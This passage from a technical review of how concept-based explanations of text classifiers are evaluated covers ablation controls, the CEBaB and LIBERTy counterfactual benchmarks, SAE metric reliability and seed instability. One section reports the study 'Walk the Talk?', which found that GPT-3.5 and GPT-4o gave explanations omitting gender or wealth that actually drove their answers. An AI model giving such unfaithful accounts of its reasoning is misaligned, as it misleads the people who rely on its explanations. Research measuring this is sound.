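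A control experiment could replace only the concepts, for example with the embeddings of 100 randomly chosen training words, and keep the same quadratic programme, tuning of $\omega$ and choice by true label. Only the gain beyond what this control achieves could be credited to VALC's concepts.

A separate experiment should select the concept to remove without using the label. Subtracting the concept with the largest share in a document's $\theta$ and recording how the classifier's probability changes would measure the comprehensiveness of VALC's explanation. An accuracy gain measures only whether removing some concept would have helped.

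### Ablating a LACOAT cluster

For each text, Yu and colleagues took the cluster that LACOAT had identified as most salient and averaged the training embeddings in it. They subtracted this average from RoBERTa's last-layer CLS embedding and ran the classifier again. As a control, they repeated the test with five random vectors of the same length and averaged the results. They count a fall in accuracy as a success, whereas Wang and colleagues count a rise.

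| Task | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the cluster | Labels changed | Accuracy after random subtraction | Labels changed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 43.98% | 96.09% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.55% | 51.78% | 46.44% | 91.93% | 0.13% |
| MNLI | 87.69% | 82.08% | 8.83% | 88.12% | 0.55% |

The accuracies before and after ablation seem to come from different sets of texts. Random subtraction changed 0.13% of the toxicity labels, but accuracy rose by 0.38 points. This is impossible on a single set, because each changed label adds at most one correct answer. The original accuracies match those reported for the full test sets, so the ablations probably used smaller samples. The shares of changed labels are more reliable because they compare the labels for the same text before and after ablation.

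These shares show that the classifier is sensitive to the vector that Yu and colleagues subtracted, but that vector may represent far more than one concept. In the last layer, LACOAT's salient token is CLS, and its cluster contains the CLS embeddings of similar training sentences. The cluster's average should therefore be close to the text's own embedding, so subtracting it removes most of what the classifier receives.

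Suppose the sign of the second number decides the label, and a positive cluster has its average at (10, 1.2). Subtracting the average moves a review at (10, 1) to (0, −0.2), which changes its label. A review at (10, 1.4) moves to (0, 0.2) and keeps its label. The reviews less positive than the average, about half the cluster, would change label whatever the cluster is about. The observed shares of 43.98% and 46.44% are close to half.

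By the same reasoning, many labels should change on MNLI, but only 8.83% did. Yu and colleagues suspect that the information for this task, which requires comparing two sentences, is spread over several concepts. The clusters might also be looser, so that their averages lie further from the individual texts. Reporting the vector's length after subtraction would show how much of the embedding the ablation removed.

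### Random directions are a weak control

Random vectors changed almost no labels, but they would change few in nearly any classifier of this size. With two labels and a linear head, only one direction in the 768-dimensional space affects the decision. The cosine of the angle between this direction and a random one has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. A vector with a cosine of 0.5 to the decisive direction would shift the scores about 14 times as much as a typical random vector of the same length. RoBERTa's head has an extra layer, so this is only an approximation.

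An average of real embeddings contains whatever all the embeddings have in common, and usually some information about the label. Almost any such average, even one from a badly chosen cluster, should therefore beat a random vector.

Subtracting the average of another cluster would be a stricter control, and the choice of cluster determines what it tests. For positive reviews that LACOAT assigns to a cluster about praise for actors, the control could subtract the average of a positive cluster about scenery. If this changes the label just as often, the result supports only the claim that the classifier detects positive reviews. If the effect is specific to the cluster about actors, the result also supports the more detailed explanation. Subtracting the average of all CLS embeddings would show how much of the effect comes from the component they share.

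In Garg and colleagues' CLVQ-VAE experiments, the measured effect of removing a code depended greatly on the control. On film reviews with RoBERTa, removing the selected code lowered the probe's accuracy by 76 points more than removing a random direction, but by only 56 points more than removing other tokens' codes.

Comparing several concept methods reveals another limit. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, introduced VQLC, a codebook method for a single layer that needs much less memory than LACOAT. They removed each method's assigned concept $v$ from the embedding by orthogonal projection,

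$$c' = c - \frac{c\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

and measured the change in the model's confidence. This is close to comprehensiveness, and it registers changes too small to alter the label.

| Model | Dataset | VQLC | K-means | LACOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | News, four classes | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews, two classes | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.484 |
| RoBERTa | Toxicity, two classes | 0.466 | 0.483 | 0.481 |
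| Llama-2 | News, four classes | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| Llama-2 | Film reviews, two classes | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| Llama-2 | Toxicity, two classes | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 |

The three methods almost tie on RoBERTa, perhaps because each projection removed nearly all the information the classifier used. If the concept vector has a cosine of 0.95 to the embedding, for example, projection removes 90% of the embedding's squared length. All three methods changed the classifier's confidence by close to the amount expected if it lost all information about the text. A confidence of 1 would then fall to 0.25 with four equally likely classes, a change of 0.75, and to 0.5 with two, a change of 0.5.

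In the extreme case where each text's "concept" is its own CLS embedding, projecting it out would leave a vector of zeros, and the classifier would have no information about the text. Such a concept would score very well on this test, as it would on VALC's read-out. So neither test can replace a limit on the number of concepts or a check that people can understand them.

On Llama-2, VQLC had the largest effect in all three datasets, but the changes were small. The difference between 0.028 and 0.010 is less than two percentage points of confidence. Judging whether 0.028 is meaningful would require comparing it with the effect of removing an unrelated concept from the same vector.

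### Activations the model never produces

Ablation can also create vectors unlike any that the model computes from text. The last operation in a BERT or RoBERTa layer rescales each vector so that its 768 numbers have a mean of zero and a variance of one, then applies a learned adjustment. Final embeddings therefore tend to have similar lengths. If subtracting a cluster's average leaves a vector near zero, the classifier receives an input unlike any it was trained on, and its prediction may be weak evidence of how it handles real texts.

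*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention move representations away from the model's natural distribution. This can happen even when the replacement values come from real inputs. For example, if two coordinates always rise and fall together, taking a high value for one from one text and a low value for the other from another text gives a combination that no text produces. According to the paper, whether the divergence is harmful depends on how the network behaves in the region where the edited vector lands.

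With a linear head, subtracting a vector changes the scores by the same amount wherever the embedding lies, so the edit cannot trigger otherwise unused behaviour, though it can still shift the scores further than any real text would. The risk of triggering such behaviour is greater with RoBERTa's two-layer head, and greater still for edits at early layers, whose effects pass through many nonlinear steps. Early edits are more informative, though, because an edit to the final CLS embedding tests only the head, not how the backbone used the words.

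Replacing a concept's amount with its average over the dataset usually distorts embeddings less than removing the concept. Suppose the first number in every embedding is near 10 and carries no information about the text. Projecting out that direction turns (10, 1) into (0, 1), a vector the model never produces, while replacing the amount with the average leaves (10, 1) almost unchanged. For interventions that are learned, a better training loss may also help. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that, on synthetic tasks, a modified loss aimed at the subspaces that affect behaviour can make such interventions work better outside the training distribution.

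Rewriting the text avoids artificial vectors, because the model computes every activation itself. Yu and colleagues replaced "laughing" with "kidding" in one negative review that BERT had labelled positive. This corrected the label, and LACOAT then matched the review to a cluster of negative opinions. In the last layer, however, the cluster and the label both come from the CLS embedding, so they would tend to change together even if the cluster's theme had no influence on the label. Changing a word can also alter several concepts, so a text-based test needs pairs of texts that differ in one known respect, which counterfactual benchmarks try to provide.

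## Testing explanations and metrics against known answers

A researcher can measure how much the food in a restaurant review affects a classifier's output by rewriting the review so that the food is bad, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the classifier on both versions. The difference between the outputs is a reference answer that does not depend on any explanation method. Researchers have also tested the metrics by using them to score models whose quality they already knew.

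### The effect of one concept

The individual causal concept effect is the change in a model's output when one concept in a text changes. If $x$ is the original text, $x'$ is the altered one and $f$ gives the probability of each label, the effect is

$$f(x') - f(x)$$

*CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022) illustrates this with a four-star review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Changing only the food gives a two-star review, "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." Suppose a classifier assigns one to five stars probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.20 for the original review, and 0.20, 0.50, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 for the edited one. The effect of changing the food is then the difference in each probability: +0.18, +0.42, 0, −0.42 and −0.18.

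An explanation method has to predict this list without seeing the edited review. Abraham and colleagues measure its error in three ways. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the predicted and measured effects, a second measure compares only their lengths, and L2, the straight-line distance between them, reflects both.

| Predicted effect | Cosine distance | Difference in length | L2 distance |
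|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right direction, half the size | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Right size, opposite direction | 2 | 0 | 1.29 |

### CEBaB

CEBaB contains 15,089 texts, made up of 2,299 real reviews from the booking site OpenTable and edited versions of them. For each edit, a crowdworker had to make one aspect of the review (food, service, ambiance or noise level) positive, negative or unmentioned, and keep the rest the same. Five workers then labelled every text for each aspect, and five gave it a star rating. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matched the editor's goal.

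The ratings also show how much each aspect matters to human readers. The table compares each aspect's effect on those readers with its effect on a BERT classifier that Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned on the reviews. Each figure is the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
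| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects, but its response to service is 45% larger than the human one. Part of that gap may come from averaging over different sets of reviews. A faithful explanation of BERT should give BERT's figure for service, even though the human figure of 0.98 would be more plausible to a restaurant critic.

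A simple baseline was the best explanation method overall. To predict what would happen if the lobster were terrible, it finds a different real review with bad food, good decor and bad service, runs the classifier on that review, and takes the difference from its output on the original. INLP, the erasure technique, tied with this baseline on cosine distance. The only other method to match the best score on any measure was S-Learner, which trains a logistic regression to predict the classifier's output from the aspect labels and then changes one label. The remaining methods did worse, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, two popular methods that represent each concept as a direction in the model's embeddings.

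Some methods had more information than others. The baseline and S-Learner used the direction of the aspect's change and predicted labels for the other aspects. TCAV and ConceptSHAP had neither, so they could not distinguish between changing good food to bad food and changing it to no mention of food. INLP also lacked this information, which makes its result more impressive.

The reference answers are approximate too. For 176 texts, two edits had the same goal, and the majority ratings of most of these pairs differed by at most one star. That difference is small compared with the effect of food, but about as large as the effect of service. CEBaB is still useful. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) used 19,684 pairs of human-edited texts to train explanation methods, whereas the original comparison gave the methods no edited pairs. *MCCE* (2024) used the benchmark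 with BERT, RoBERTa and Llama-3, and hid one or two of the four aspects to see how missing concepts affect the error.

### LIBERTy

CEBaB's reviews are short and have only four concepts. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) is a successor with longer texts and more complicated relationships between concepts. It has three datasets: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, medical self-reports, and personal statements from job applicants. Each has at least eight concepts and an average text length between 311 and 351 words.

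A structural causal model generates the data. This is a set of equations, each of which sets one concept from the concepts that influence it plus random noise. GPT-4o then turns the concept values into a text, following a template and the details of an invented author. To produce a counterfactual for a job applicant, Toker and colleagues do the following:

1. They keep the noise, the template and the invented author from the original.
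2. They change one concept, such as the applicant's gender.
3. They recompute every concept that depends on it, such as education, and have GPT-4o write the text again with its random sampling switched off.

They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on each dataset and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Besides the average of CEBaB's three errors, they report order-faithfulness, the share of comparisons in which a method correctly ranks two changes by their effect on a label's probability. This measure suits methods whose scores have no natural scale, and guessing would score about half.

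| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by embeddings from an encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept labels, as in CEBaB's baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by embeddings from a pretrained encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
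| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (medical data and open models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

An eighth method, ConceptSHAP, ranked concepts only for a whole dataset. The top method in the table did best when explaining DeBERTa-v3, with an order-faithfulness of 0.88, and scored 0.70 on GPT-4o. If its encoder is also a DeBERTa model, like the pretrained encoder in the table, the similarity between the two models may account for part of the higher score on DeBERTa-v3.

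Language-model counterfactuals had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which CEBaB uses as its reference, whereas LIBERTy rewards methods for following the process that generated the data. This suggests a problem with using LIBERTy to test faithfulness. A hiring classifier might use education but not gender. If changing an applicant's gender in the simulated world also changes their education, then by LIBERTy's definition gender affects the classifier's output. Correctly explaining that the classifier doesn't use gender would therefore lower a method's score. The total effect of gender depends on both the simulated world and the classifier, and for many purposes a user wants to know only about the classifier.

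### Latent concepts on these benchmarks

Neither set of experiments includes VALC, LACOAT or CLVQ-VAE. CEBaB and LIBERTy start from named concepts and need a predicted effect for each one, while these three methods find their own concepts and do not predict effects.

Order-faithfulness would make such a test possible for VALC. One could fit VALC to the original CEBaB reviews, use the aspect labels to match its concepts to food, service, ambiance and noise, and add up the shares in $\theta$ for each aspect. If editing what a review says about the food changes BERT's output more than editing what it says about the service, food should have the larger share. I expect VALC to struggle when a reviewer describes the decor at length and complains about the food in three words, because $\theta$ depends on how much of the text belongs to each concept. Attention counts could correct for this if they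 track importance. A useful control would count the words about each aspect.

A poor result would not rule out every use for VALC. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do relatively badly on tasks where the concept is specified in advance, but are good for finding unknown concepts. They cite an evaluation on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names, in which classifiers trained on an SAE's code did not beat classifiers trained on the model's own embeddings. They attribute this to the information lost in the SAE's reconstruction, and VALC's 100 proportions must lose information too. An analyst who already suspects that service matters can use CEBaB's matching baseline, but that baseline can't be used to find concepts that nobody has labelled.

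Concepts that VALC discovers can still be tested once they are known. If VALC attributes an error to "farming," someone can edit that concept out of the text and run the model again.

### Comparing explanations with measured effects

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, applied this idea to explanations that language models write for their own answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It picked the woman 74% of the time. After the researchers swapped the genders, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

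Their method computes two numbers for each concept in a question. The first is the concept's causal effect, measured by the average KL divergence between the model's answers to edited versions of the question and its answers to the original. The second is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts. GPT-4o identifies the concepts and edits the question by removing a concept or changing its value. Unlike LIBERTy, the method holds the other concepts fixed, so it aims to measure the direct effect.

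With 50 sampled answers to each version of a question, the estimated effects are noisy. Matton and colleagues reduce the noise with a hierarchical Bayesian model. For each edit, a logistic regression has a coefficient $\beta$ for every answer, which measures how far the edit shifts the odds of that answer. The coefficients for concepts in the same category $K$, such as social identity, share a prior:

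$$\beta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_K^2)$$

The model learns $\sigma_K$ from the whole dataset. If identity has had large effects in other questions, $\sigma_K$ is large, and the estimate for a new question can be large too. The mean is zero because gender, for example, may favour one answer in one question and a different answer in another.

In a simplified example, the data alone give a coefficient estimate of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.6. Combining the two Gaussians multiplies this estimate by $\sigma_K^2/(\sigma_K^2+0.36)$. The result is 0.12 when $\sigma_K = 0.2$ and 0.96 when $\sigma_K = 1.2$. Matton and colleagues fit the full model with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which avoids variational inference's tendency to understate uncertainty. A second hierarchical model pools the faithfulness scores of different questions.

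They tested three models, all since superseded, on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. Brackets contain 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models is uncertain. Individual questions are more informative. One describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had an effect of 0.64, but its explanations never mentioned wealth. They always mentioned what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined", citing the question's ambiguity. When Matton and colleagues removed the details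 about wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for help, even though the question was no less ambiguous. They attribute the original refusal to safety training, which the explanations do not mention.

The correlation across this question's three concepts is −0.50, based on the paper's rounded figures. The hierarchical model gives −0.34 because it pulls the score towards GPT-4o's average on the other questions. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, even though wealth had an effect of 0.28 and only 2% of the model's explanations mentioned it. A high score therefore does not rule out a serious omission, and a user would need to see each concept's effect separately.

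The pooling depends on sensible categories. GPT-4o proposed 40 categories for the social bias questions, and Matton and colleagues merged them into three, so race and wealth, for instance, share one $\sigma_K$. They acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. Like comprehensiveness, the method can miss a concept's influence when another concept is enough to produce the same answer.

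The same comparison could work for VALC, using a concept's share of the document instead of the rate at which explanations mention it. Someone would first have to describe each Gaussian precisely enough for an editor to remove the concept from a text.

### Simulatability

An explanation has simulatability if it helps a person or another model predict what the explained model will do. The natural measure is how much more accurate those predictions are with the explanation than without it. The nursing example shows how a plausible explanation can fail, because a reader who believed GPT-3.5's account of age and skills would wrongly expect the 26-year-old to remain the favourite after the swap.

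To test whether explanations help people predict a model's labels, a study must also measure how well people do without them. If a sentiment classifier is right 90% of the time, a person can predict most of its labels just by reading the reviews. An explanation that raised that person's accuracy from 88% to 89% would have helped little, even though 89% is high. Garg and colleagues' word-cloud study had no such baseline.

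An explanation can also reveal the model's label without explaining it. For example, a reader who sees a cluster of enthusiastic reviews can infer that the label is "positive" without learning what made it positive. To prevent this, an experimenter can show people explanations for one set of texts and then have them predict the model's labels for new texts without explanations. The experimenter can also ask them what the model will do after a specific edit. Matton and colleagues cite earlier work that tested explanations this way, with people predicting a language model's answers to counterfactual questions.

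Success still would not prove that the explanation is faithful, because a concept that is only correlated with the label, such as "horror" in the earlier film-review example, can help people predict the label. Read-out tests have the same problem. Asking people to predict labels for edited reviews would expose the mistake.

### Auditing the metrics for sparse autoencoders

A metric should be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements give similar results, and valid, meaning that it measures what its users think it measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked both for SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Three of SAEBench's tests are the most relevant here.

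**Sparse probing** trains a classifier to detect a property, such as a text's language, from only $k$ of the SAE's concepts. The score is the classifier's accuracy.

**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, its training data might contain only male professors and female nurses, so that it partly learns gender instead of profession. The experimenter removes the $N$ SAE concepts most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns:

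$$\text{SCR} = \frac{\text{accuracy after removal} - \text{biased accuracy}}{\text{unbiased accuracy} - \text{biased accuracy}}$$

If the three accuracies are 75%, 60% and 90%, SCR is 0.5.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** measures whether removing concepts damages only the intended classifier. If removing the $N$ concepts most important for detecting nurses lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 25 points and the accuracy of the classifiers for other professions by 5 points on average, TPP is 0.20.

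Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. He used the spread of the scores to calculate how much two SAEs' scores must differ for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | 0.351 | 0.086 |
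| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, $N=500$ | 0.345 | 0.039 |

For TPP with 50 concepts removed, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score.

Testing validity requires SAEs of known quality. Chanin used simulated activations, each a sum of a few directions from a known list of 16,384. He trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 concepts, and measured how closely their directions matched the true ones. The table gives the rank correlation between this match and each test's score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the test ranks the SAEs correctly. The settings are 1, 4 and 16 concepts for sparse probing and 10, 100 and 500 for the other tests.

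| Test | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, mixed properties | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP, directions the SAEs should have learned | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, directions too rare for them to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP tracks quality better on directions that the SAEs lacked the capacity to learn, which suggests that it measures something other than quality. At SCR's usual setting of 10 removals, a perfect dictionary, with the true directions and exact amounts, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although SCR otherwise looks reasonable at that setting. This is possibly because removing one concept from a perfect dictionary is enough to eliminate the bias, and the other nine removals may destroy information the classifier needs. In other versions of the simulation, SCR's correlation at this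 setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90.

Simulated activations are simpler than real ones and fit the SAE's assumptions exactly, so a test that fails on them is hard to trust on a language model. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the SCR and TPP scores with 500 concepts removed fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends that researchers abandon both tests.

The other tests also have trouble separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On SCR at $N=10$, a different variant scored best for each seed. Sparse probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable test of concept quality, but it is a read-out test, so it cannot show that the language model uses the concepts.

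Baker and Li had the same problem with a variational SAE (vSAE). They compared one vSAE with one Top-K SAE, both trained on a small Pythia model, on telling professors from nurses. The vSAE had a fixed variance and no sampling, and it used only 1,474 of its 8,192 concepts. Having fewer concepts can raise both scores by making it easier to remove the right ones, so Baker and Li restricted the Top-K SAE to its 1,474 most used concepts.

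| Test | vSAE | Restricted Top-K SAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.102 | 0.020 | +0.082 |
| TPP | 0.106 | 0.191 | −0.085 |

The vSAE is clearly better on SCR but clearly worse on TPP. Resampling the test data gave 95% intervals of 0.024 to 0.150 for the SCR difference and −0.090 to −0.081 for the TPP difference, so chance variation in the test set does not explain the conflict. Averaging does not explain it either, because the results conflicted whether Baker and Li removed 2, 5, 10 or 20 concepts. They had predicted that SCR would depend on rarely used concepts and TPP on common ones, but both depended on concepts with similar rates of use.

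SCR's formula may account for its wider interval. When the biased and unbiased accuracies are close, the denominator is small, so a minor change in accuracy changes the score a lot. If they differ by 2 points, for instance, a 1-point error in the accuracy after removal changes SCR by 0.5. This does not explain why the two differences have opposite signs. Either test alone would have given a statistically convincing result, but the two results favour different SAEs. The comparison is weak evidence about variational SAEs in general, because it involves only one pair of SAEs, and the Top-K SAE was trained with an extra term to revive unused concepts and the vSAE was not.

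## Whether the concepts are unique, well estimated and rightly named

Chanin could grade sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because he had built the activations from a known list of directions, but nobody has such a list for BERT. Two analysts can fit the same method to the same embeddings and get different concepts, and both sets may fit the embeddings equally well. An analyst must also estimate each concept from limited text and choose a name for it, and readers of the explanation often see only the name.

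### Different concepts, same fit

Suppose a two-number embedding is the sum of two directions, each multiplied by a latent amount. The direction (1, 0) represents praise of the food and (0, 1) represents praise of the service, and both amounts have a standard Gaussian prior. A review that praises both equally has the code (1, 1).

Rotating the directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first stands for praise in general, and the second for how much better the service was than the food. The same review now has the code (1.41, 0), which rebuilds its embedding exactly. Rotation doesn't change a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, so each embedding has the same likelihood under both models, even though the original model explains the review with two concepts and the rotated model with one.

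Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem extends to any continuous prior whose latent variables are independent. One can convert each variable to a standard Gaussian, rotate them together, and convert back. The new variables have the same distribution as the old ones, but each is a mixture of all the old ones. Infinitely many rotations do this, so data alone cannot single out the original variables. The analyst has to assume something more about the variables or about how they produce the data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on image datasets and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

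Sparsity is one such extra assumption. A review that praises only the food has the code (1, 0) before the rotation and (0.71, −0.71) after it. The L1 penalty is 1 for the first code and 1.41 for the second, so it is lower with the original directions. For the review that praises both, the penalties are 2 and 1.41, so it is lower with the rotated ones. An SAE will therefore tend to separate food from service only if enough reviews praise one without the other. According to Costa and Tolooshams, theorems that guarantee recovery of the true dictionary typically assume independent sparse codes and directions that overlap little. Good restaurants often have both good food and good service, so independence is doubtful even in this simple case.

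VALC makes a different assumption, that embeddings come from a mixture of Gaussians, which in theory helps a good deal. Statisticians have known since the 1960s that a finite Gaussian mixture uniquely determines its components, apart from their order. But this result assumes unlimited data, clusters that really are Gaussian and the right number of components. Suppose four equally common groups of texts lie at the corners of a square, with politics on the left, sport on the right, negative texts at the bottom and positive texts at the top. With two concepts, a split by topic and a split by sentiment fit equally well, and which one the analyst gets depends on the starting values. Wang and colleagues ran their editing experiments only once because concept editing is deterministic. But the concepts themselves come from a fit that depends on its starting values, so a second fit could have produced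 different ones.

More varied data can also remove the ambiguity. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a linear function of the latent variables. It assumes several datasets, each collected under a condition that favours certain values of some concepts. One dataset might contain mostly reviews of restaurants with good food, and another mostly reviews of restaurants with poor service. If the conditions vary enough and the concepts are linearly independent, the data determine the concepts up to their order, scale and zero point. The number of datasets needed grows with the number of concepts, not with the number of latent dimensions. VALC and most SAEs use a single pooled corpus, which lacks this information.

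### Training again with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. For an SAE with 131,000 concepts, trained on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the concepts were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in three language models. Top-K SAEs depended on the seed more than L1 SAEs did, even at equal sparsity. They recommend treating an SAE's concepts as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" instead of a complete list of what the model uses.

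The percentage depends on the definition of "shared". *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows their procedure, pairs the concepts of two SAEs one to one. In its strictest measure, a pair counts as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both produce it, with cosine similarities above 0.7. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead finds each concept's nearest neighbour in the other SAE and averages the similarities, which is more lenient because several concepts can have the same neighbour.

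Low agreement would matter less if the concepts that change were unimportant. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that each concept reappears in an independently trained SAE. The stable concepts carried most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic test, different seeds found the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different directions, much as in the food and service example. *PhysSAE* (2026) found something similar in networks that solve physics equations. Matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the paper's measure of where causal influence lies remained stable even when the networks themselves were retrained.

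These results suggest that an analyst should trust a recurring concept more than one that appears in a single run. They also suggest that an SAE that reconstructs activations well may still have concepts that another run would not find. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour "does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

Stability alone isn't evidence of correctness. *Aligned Training* attributes part of the instability to the encoder and decoder being free to rotate separately, and reports that aligning them makes SAEs more consistent. But it also claims that an earlier design, archetypal SAEs, was stable because every run started from the same initial values. LACOAT's clustering has no random seed, so it returns the same clusters every time, whether or not they are correct. A better test for LACOAT would be to cluster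 different samples of the training texts and see which clusters recur.

### Concepts that form curves

Some disagreement between seeds may arise because a concept is not a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose values vary continuously. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, the days of the week form a ring, and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Such curved, low-dimensional shapes are called manifolds. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" group to the centre of the "Thursday" group, the model's next-word probabilities also changed gradually. The model's predictions therefore depend on positions along the curve as well as on the named points.

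A simplified colour circle shows why an SAE could describe the same manifold in several ways. If red, green and blue lie 120 degrees apart on a flat circle, every hue is a sum of at most two of these directions, in positive amounts. The same is true of yellow, cyan and magenta, which lie halfway between them. If all hues are equally common, both sets have the same reconstruction error and the same average L1 penalty. Each direction in one set has a cosine of 0.5 with its nearest neighbours in the other, so no concepts would match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both SAEs have recovered the whole circle.

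Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. These SAEs spread each manifold over many partly redundant directions, each active on a limited stretch, although an SAE could in principle devote a small, fixed group of directions to each manifold. On the manifold representing calendar years, many directions responded to the final digit and were active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. Someone who examined one of these directions alone might name it after a few particular years and miss the system it belongs to.

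Cosine similarity worked poorly for finding the groups, because directions that cover different parts of a curve need not point the same way. Bhalla and colleagues got better results by modeling which concepts tend to be active together and which exclude each other. This recovered known manifolds, such as temperature, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still call grouping after training a workaround, because it can go wrong when a concept belongs to several manifolds.

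A mixture of Gaussians has a similar difficulty. VALC can describe a short stretch of a curve with one elongated Gaussian, but a ring needs several, and the boundaries between them are partly arbitrary. A small change in the embedding could then switch the explanation from one concept to another.

### Estimating a concept from 490 words

VALC's ability to fit elongated clusters depends on the covariance matrix of each concept. In 768 dimensions this matrix is symmetric, so it has

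$$\frac{768 \times 769}{2} = 295{,}296$$

free entries, and the centre has 768 more. M10 contains about 49,000 words, which leaves about 490 for each of 100 concepts. If Wang and colleagues fitted the concepts only to the training texts, which are 80% of the data, the figure is about 390.

Each word supplies 768 numbers, so the comparison is less extreme than 490 against 295,296. But if each word belongs almost entirely to one concept, the concept's 490 points span at most 489 dimensions after their centre is subtracted. That leaves at least 279 directions in which the concept's words do not vary. The raw variance estimate in those directions is zero, which makes the Gaussian density undefined.

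Even a corpus with more words than dimensions gives distorted estimates. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and the words are independent, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the approximate range of the estimated variances.

| Dataset | Words per concept | Estimated variances when all true variances are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| M10 | 490 | 0 to 5.1 |
| BBC News | 2,670 | 0.21 to 2.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7,830 | 0.47 to 1.7 |

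The real distortion is probably larger, because the words in a document are not independent, some concepts will have far fewer words than average, and unequal attention counts reduce the effective amount of data.

VALC's smoothing prior has to fill the gaps. Suppose the prior expects a variance of 1 in every direction and has as much influence as $m$ words. In a direction where the concept's 490 words do not vary, the estimate is approximately

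$$\frac{m}{m+490}$$

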